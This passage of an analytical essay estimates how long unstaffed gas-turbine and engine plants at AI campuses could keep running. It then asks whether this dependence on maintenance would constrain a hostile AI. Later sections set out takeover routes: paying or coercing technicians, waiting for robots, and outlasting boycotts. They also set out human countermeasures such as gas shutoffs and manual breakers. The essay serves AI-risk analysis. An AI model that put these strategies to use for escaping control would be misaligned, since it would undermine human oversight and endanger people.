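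These tests are direct evidence that a large piston engine can run for a month untouched. They are weaker evidence about longer periods. Six runs of 720 hours add up to 4,320 hours without a failure, which rules out a mean time between failures below about 1,400 hours with 95% confidence, but only if there were no unsuccessful attempts. The final 30-day test took place between June 19 and September 5, a span of about 11 weeks. The Navy didn't explain the extra time, which could be due to preparation or to an earlier run that failed.

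The engines were also diesels, which have no spark plugs, and each team could prepare its engine carefully beforehand. An operator who knew a campus was about to lose its crew could do the same, but after a sudden evacuation the engines would be at different stages of their service schedules.

A more ambitious Pentagon project is a ship called Defiant, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, built to operate for up to a year without human intervention. It has not yet shown that it can. Its first ocean voyage, in September 2025, lasted five days, and it later covered another 1,000 nautical miles. Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability, and in March 2026 the ship was still in acceptance trials for its control software, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. The program's manager said that reliability becomes the hardest problem when nobody is on board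 to maintain the systems. DARPA designed the ship from the start to run without people, and no gas plant at an AI campus is known to have been designed that way.

### How an engine plant runs down

The equivalent engine plant has 26 engines of 11 MW and needs 19 of them to supply 200 MW. No fleet-wide failure rate for large gas engines is available to match the turbine data, so the IEEE turbine figure has to stand in for it here. With all 26 engines running, the plant loses full load at the eighth failure, after

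5,071 × (1/26 + 1/25 + … + 1/19) = about 1,820 hours, or 76 days

That is slightly less than the 80 days for nine turbines. Having more units makes the result more predictable but doesn't extend the average, because the two plants have about the same proportion of spare capacity. After 30 days, the engine plant would have a 98% chance of still carrying its full load, compared with 89% for the turbine plant. Each failure also removes only 11 MW, so the controls have to compensate for a much smaller loss of power.

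At OpenAI's much larger Shackelford County campus, 460 to 490 engines would run on the hottest days, and at the IEEE rate one would stop every ten or eleven hours. Under the original plan for 541 engines, the reserve would last three to five weeks in that heat, or about ten weeks in mild weather, when 400 engines are enough.

Running out of oil could stop an engine plant sooner than random failures would. If one road tanker of 25,000 liters feeds the 26 engines automatically, it lasts about three weeks. After that, each engine has only the oil inside it. A J624 holds about 1,000 liters and burns about 25 liters a day. If it could lose 200 liters, which is a guess, before its low-level switch shut it down, it would run for another eight days.

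Every engine would run low on oil at about the same time, much as Viking Sky's did. A larger tank would prevent this, and the owner could easily store the roughly 110,000 liters needed for three months, but the pumps and valves that refill the engines would also have to work that long without attention. Steady topping up would also slow the oil's decline even if nobody changed it, because it adds the equivalent of a J624's whole oil charge about every 40 days. Dirt and metal particles from wear would still build up, though, and the filters would clog.

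Spark plugs come next. If every engine started with new plugs, they would wear out after about three to five and a half months of constant running, and the whole plant would fail over a fairly short period. If technicians had been servicing a few engines each week, some plugs would already be nearly worn out when they left. Assuming plugs last 3,000 hours and their ages are evenly spread, the eighth engine would stop after about 38 days.

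The computers could extend both times by keeping some engines switched off, since an idle engine doesn't burn oil or wear out its plugs. If the plant started with new plugs and the computers cut the load to 100 MW, they could run ten engines at a time and rotate through all 26. The plugs would then last 7 to 14 months. Oil use would fall by about half, so the 110,000-liter tank would last about six months. But random failures would continue, and each reserve engine needs a charged battery or compressed air to start.

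Valves could also start to burn over the same period, because nobody would reset their clearances. A remote operator can do little about a burned valve except stop the engine or reduce its load.

### What stops first

The table lists these limits in order for plants with no special preparation. The turbine ranges use the LM2500 estimate and the IEEE figure, with no faults cleared remotely. The engine figures are for the 26-engine plant, except the one from the J624. A shared fault could stop either plant at any point.

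| Time without people | What stops or runs out | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any time | Every unit, after a shared gas, control or oil fault | Measured in Taiwan and on Viking Sky; the chance at a campus is a judgment |
| 2–4 hours after a blackout | Batteries carrying the full load | Judgment from typical battery sizes |
| About 8 days | J624 engines with no automatic oil refill | Calculation, using a judgment about usable oil |
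| 3–4 weeks | Engine plant with one tanker of oil | Calculation, using the same judgment |
| 3–11 weeks | Turbine plant's full load | Calculation from measured failure rates |
| 30 days | Nothing, in six successful Navy diesel tests | Measured |
| About 5 weeks | Engine plant's full load, if spark plugs are of mixed ages | Calculation from typical plug life |
| 2–6 months | Turbine air filters, sooner in heavy dust or smoke | Judgment from normal replacement schedules |
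| 2–7 months | Turbine plant's half load | Calculation from measured failure rates |
| 3–5½ months | Spark plugs that were new at the start | Calculation from typical plug life |
| 6–20 months | Last turbine, if failures are independent | Calculation; a year or less is more likely, as a judgment |
| About 3 years | Turbine hot sections, if anything else has lasted that long | Measured in plants with crews |

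## Does the dependence on maintenance limit what a hostile AI could do?

An AI system that killed or drove away the people who maintain its power plants would probably lose most of its electricity within months. Several writers on AI risk conclude that a hostile system would therefore have reason to keep those people alive and cooperative, at least until machines could do their work. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would suddenly kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a hostile AI could do harm while it kept paying the workers and their suppliers.

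The argument concerns future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's AI can't make humanity lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning far ahead, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things.

### Who makes the argument

The fullest version of this argument is in AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might*, a blog post about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world profoundly. It responds to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would doom itself too, because people run the power plants and make the replacement parts. Its chips would also wear out after about five to seven years,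 and the engineers who make new ones learn much of their craft from each other. An AI that killed everyone before testing whether it could do all this work would be risking its own survival.

Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organization, led a 2025 study of whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things the AI would need: the goal of extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to continue without human support. His team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The Sociable, a technology news site, describes the last requirement as the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers."

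Vermeer's argument, unlike that of AI Impacts, assumes only that killing everyone takes time, not that the AI wants to survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and to reach them the AI would have to keep operating after society collapsed.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for forecasters. She means AI systems that, together with their chips, factories and robots, could go on making copies of themselves if every human died. If AIs wiped people out before reaching that point, they would die out too. Cotra mentions power plant maintenance as a job people might still be doing. But she doesn't think dependence makes people safe, because AIs could manipulate or coerce some people into providing what the AIs need, or take over the world while still relying on human labor.

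The argument needs four claims to be true:

- The AI's computers can't run for long without human work.
- The maintainers would stop working if the AI turned against people.
- The power would fail before the AI had replaced the maintainers or finished what it set out to do.
- The AI would care whether it kept running.

### Do the computers need people?

A hostile AI whose computers run on gas power would depend on people to maintain its power supply. The last turbine at an unstaffed nine-turbine plant would probably stop within about a year, even if gas kept arriving. If everyone died, the gas fields, processing plants and pipelines would also lose their crews. Many of the compressors that move the gas run on the same kinds of engines and turbines as the data centers, so the gas could stop arriving before the data center's own machines failed.

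Solar power depends less on people because panels need no fuel, have no moving parts, and can last for decades. The batteries and inverters wear out sooner, but a site with a large solar array and plenty of spares could probably power a small part of its computers for years. The dependence on maintenance is therefore more likely to reduce the amount of computing that survives than to eliminate it.

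### Would the maintainers stop working?

A hostile AI would need living technicians to service the turbines, but they would normally keep doing so unless they learned of a reason to stop. At many campuses, the technicians work for a contractor such as VoltaGrid and have no part in running the computers. An oil change is the same job whether the computers are serving customers or a hostile AI, so the AI might not have to deceive the crew as long as the contractor kept getting paid.

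Paying people to maintain the engines wouldn't cost much. By Snyder and Devine's 2014 rule of thumb for gas engines, all the maintenance for a constant 29 MW load would cost about $1.8 million to $3.3 million a year. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies threats to humanity, similarly argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI with access to money could hire people for the tasks it needed done.

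Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* suggested that AIs no smarter than humans could still win by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. In a 2023 discussion on his newsletter, Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked what an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers would do. He argued that it would need factories to build an army of robots, that local officials would want to meet the chief executive before granting a permit, and that some of the workers would realize what they were making and report it.

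Lee's objection is convincing for a weapons factory, but it hardly applies to a power plant that already has its permits and whose crew is doing the same work it did last year. People would be more likely to become suspicious if the AI needed something unusual, such as a new plant in a remote place or a very large stock of turbine parts.

An AI might also force people to work. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, or roughly 0.01% of the population. This comparison omits the German army, which had already invaded, and an AI would need some comparable means of force. People under occupation have a reason to keep their power stations running, because they need the electricity themselves. The crew of an off-grid campus wouldn't have that reason, since they could walk out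 without cutting power to anyone's home.

Technicians forced to do maintenance would also be hard to supervise. One who resented the work could leave a bearing slightly misaligned or ignore a small crack, and the damage might not show for months.

### How many people would an AI need?

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. Cotra thinks that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for an AI takeover. Lee doubts that it will fall so far, even with millions of robots, because the remaining human jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if an essential mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, someone has to be at that mine.

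For a single power plant over a limited time, however, the number is already small.

| How long the AI needs the power | People needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks, perhaps months | None | Machines run until they fail |
| One and a half to three years, full load | Dozens at most for a 200 MW turbine plant | A skilled crew with no new parts; crew size is a judgment |
| Several years, small load | Perhaps five to ten | Judgment from crews at peaking plants |
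| Decades, full load | Many thousands | Judgment from the foundries, alloy makers, depots and mines involved |
| Indefinitely, with new chips | Tens of millions | Cotra's guess for today |

A hostile AI would need less maintenance if it ran on a small part of the usual load. If the nine-turbine plant ran one turbine at a time, it could supply about 29 MW, or 14% of its usual load. At roughly 2 kW per AI chip, including cooling, that would power about 14,000 chips. Running one turbine all year would add up to about a fifth more hours than the combined total for all eight turbines at each of the Houston plants in 2022, which a crew of four looked after. The idle turbines and roughly 86,000 idle chips would provide spare parts.

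That would be far less computing than a large AI company uses, but it could run many copies of an existing model. An AI could also do more with the same power by making its software more efficient, and Cotra expects self-sufficient AIs to try this early on.

But a crew of ten needs food, medicine and transport, and the Houston crews could also call on traveling teams and PROENERGY's depot. An AI that had destroyed the rest of the economy would have to supply all this some other way, and spare parts would eventually run out. A few crews could keep a small share of the computers running for years, but only a large industrial economy could keep them running indefinitely.

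### Could an AI wait for robots?

The dependence on maintenance gives a patient AI a reason to delay an attack until robots can do the work. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined very capable AI systems controlling today's robots as they weld and build. At first, the AI could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Whoever built a robot economy first would gain huge economic and military advantages, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to help build it.

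Lee agrees that AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace them, perhaps by a decade or more. During that time, an AI would still need people, but they might not have to be turbine specialists, which would make it easier to replace a crew that refused to work.

Forecasts of full self-sufficiency differ widely. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He expects robots to take a long time to become cheap, durable and easy to repair, and he also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the semiconductor factories if everyone in the industry disappeared, even if they left the machines and textbooks behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such tasks because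 automating them is profitable, and that more capable AI will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

A turbine depot would pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Even with Rosatom's backing, Russia's first LM6000 repair without GE took about a year. An AI with good robots could probably learn faster, but it would still have to wait for test runs and castings.

#### Would people notice?

AI Impacts thinks it would be easier to see an AI practicing chip manufacturing or running its own grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that an AI would have to secure fuel, backup power, staff and contractors before it could act safely. That preparation might give people months or years to notice something wrong and strengthen their controls. Cotra also suggests watching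 for steps toward self-sufficiency as a warning sign.

Companies already want to automate maintenance, so a patient hostile AI might have to do very little that looked suspicious to end its dependence on human technicians. A robot that learned to change spark plugs in Shackelford County would be a commercial success and would not raise suspicion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Takeover Not Required* argues more broadly that people will willingly hand over important systems, after which AIs could build their own power supplies and supply chains. Researchers at RAND warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

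Governments are also poorly prepared to use the extra time. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found that governments have no shared framework or agreed warning signs for AI loss of control.

A reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity so that computers would keep needing people. The ban would have to apply worldwide and would give up much of the economic benefit of robotics. Lee prefers to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure, which would also be costly but wouldn't require banning every capable machine.

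### Would a few months be enough?

The answer depends on what the AI is trying to do. In one scenario that Vermeer's team studied, the AI would heat the planet until nobody could survive, which would require a few hundred million tons of powerful greenhouse gases. Making them would take a large industry with working power plants, so an AI couldn't do it during the few months that an abandoned gas plant might last. A pandemic would spread much faster, but the AI would still have to find the isolated communities that survived it.

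An AI with a narrower goal might need only days. It could also do enormous harm without killing everyone, and the argument from maintenance doesn't rule that out.

The AI may not care about its survival. AI Impacts accepts that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, because survival helps achieve them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seek power, but AI Impacts points out that some people commit murder-suicide, so an intelligent being can choose to destroy itself along with others.

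Dependence on maintenance can deter only an AI that understands it, and an AI could simply make a mistake. It might overestimate its robots or overlook the oil supply, attack too early, and lose its power supply a few months later, too late to help its victims.

### Refusing service as a means of pressure

If people discovered that an AI had turned hostile, maintenance workers could refuse to service its turbines and engines, and manufacturers could withhold parts. There is no known study of how long this would take to organize. The guesses in the table start from when the people concerned agree that there is a problem.

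| Action | Time to organize (guess) | Time until the plant loses full load |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on site closes the gas valve or opens the breakers | Minutes to hours | Minutes, or 2–4 hours with large batteries |
| The gas company stops deliveries | Hours to days | Minutes to hours, or longer if the site has stored fuel |
| The whole crew walks out | Days to weeks | About 3 weeks to 3 months for turbines |
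| Manufacturers and depots stop service, but the crew stays | Weeks to more than a year | About 1½ to 3 years for turbines |

After a walkout, the computers could keep running for longer than the walkout took to organize. A boycott by manufacturers would take even longer to stop them. GE took almost 16 months to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and its departure did not quickly cause a power shortage. An AI facing a similar boycott would have years to look for other suppliers or train replacement workers.

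A refusal to provide maintenance would also work only if no one else stepped in. A strike at one campus fails if another contractor sends a crew, and a boycott weakens if a single good depot keeps working. A data center's owner could prepare for a refusal by buying spare hot sections.

Cutting off a data center's fuel or power is much faster than withholding maintenance. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* notes that during the Texas emergency of February 2021, the grid operator disconnected about 10,500 MW of customers' demand at the peak. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec can give cryptocurrency miners on a special tariff two hours' notice to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak. Neither measure was designed for AI, but both show that utilities can cut large loads quickly when they have the authority.

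A grid operator cannot stop the computers on a campus that generates its own power by cutting off its electricity. The owner's generators need a lot of maintenance, so people could eventually stop the computers by withholding it, but this is slower than cutting grid power. Shutting off the gas supply is still a fast way to stop them, provided that someone outside the AI's control can do it. A hand-operated gas valve and a manual breaker would therefore be useful, even though motorized ones make the plant easier to run remotely.

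In most cases, people who could organize workers to refuse to maintain the turbines and engines could simply turn off the gas instead. If a hostile AI killed everyone, nobody could do either, so the dependence on maintenance would matter only beforehand, as a reason for the AI to keep people alive.

Refusing service would be most useful between those extremes, for example if an AI or its human allies controlled the campus and its gas supply but still had to buy parts from companies elsewhere. A foundry or depot could refuse without anyone going near the site. A refusal would also be harder to reverse than closing a gas valve, because the AI's allies might reopen the valve in minutes, while a new set of turbine blades can take a year or more to make.

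The pressure would increase as the machines wore out. A boycott would take effect much faster around 2029 than in 2027, because many of the turbines that started up in 2026 will be due for new hot sections then. But by then, robots may be able to do more of the crew's work.
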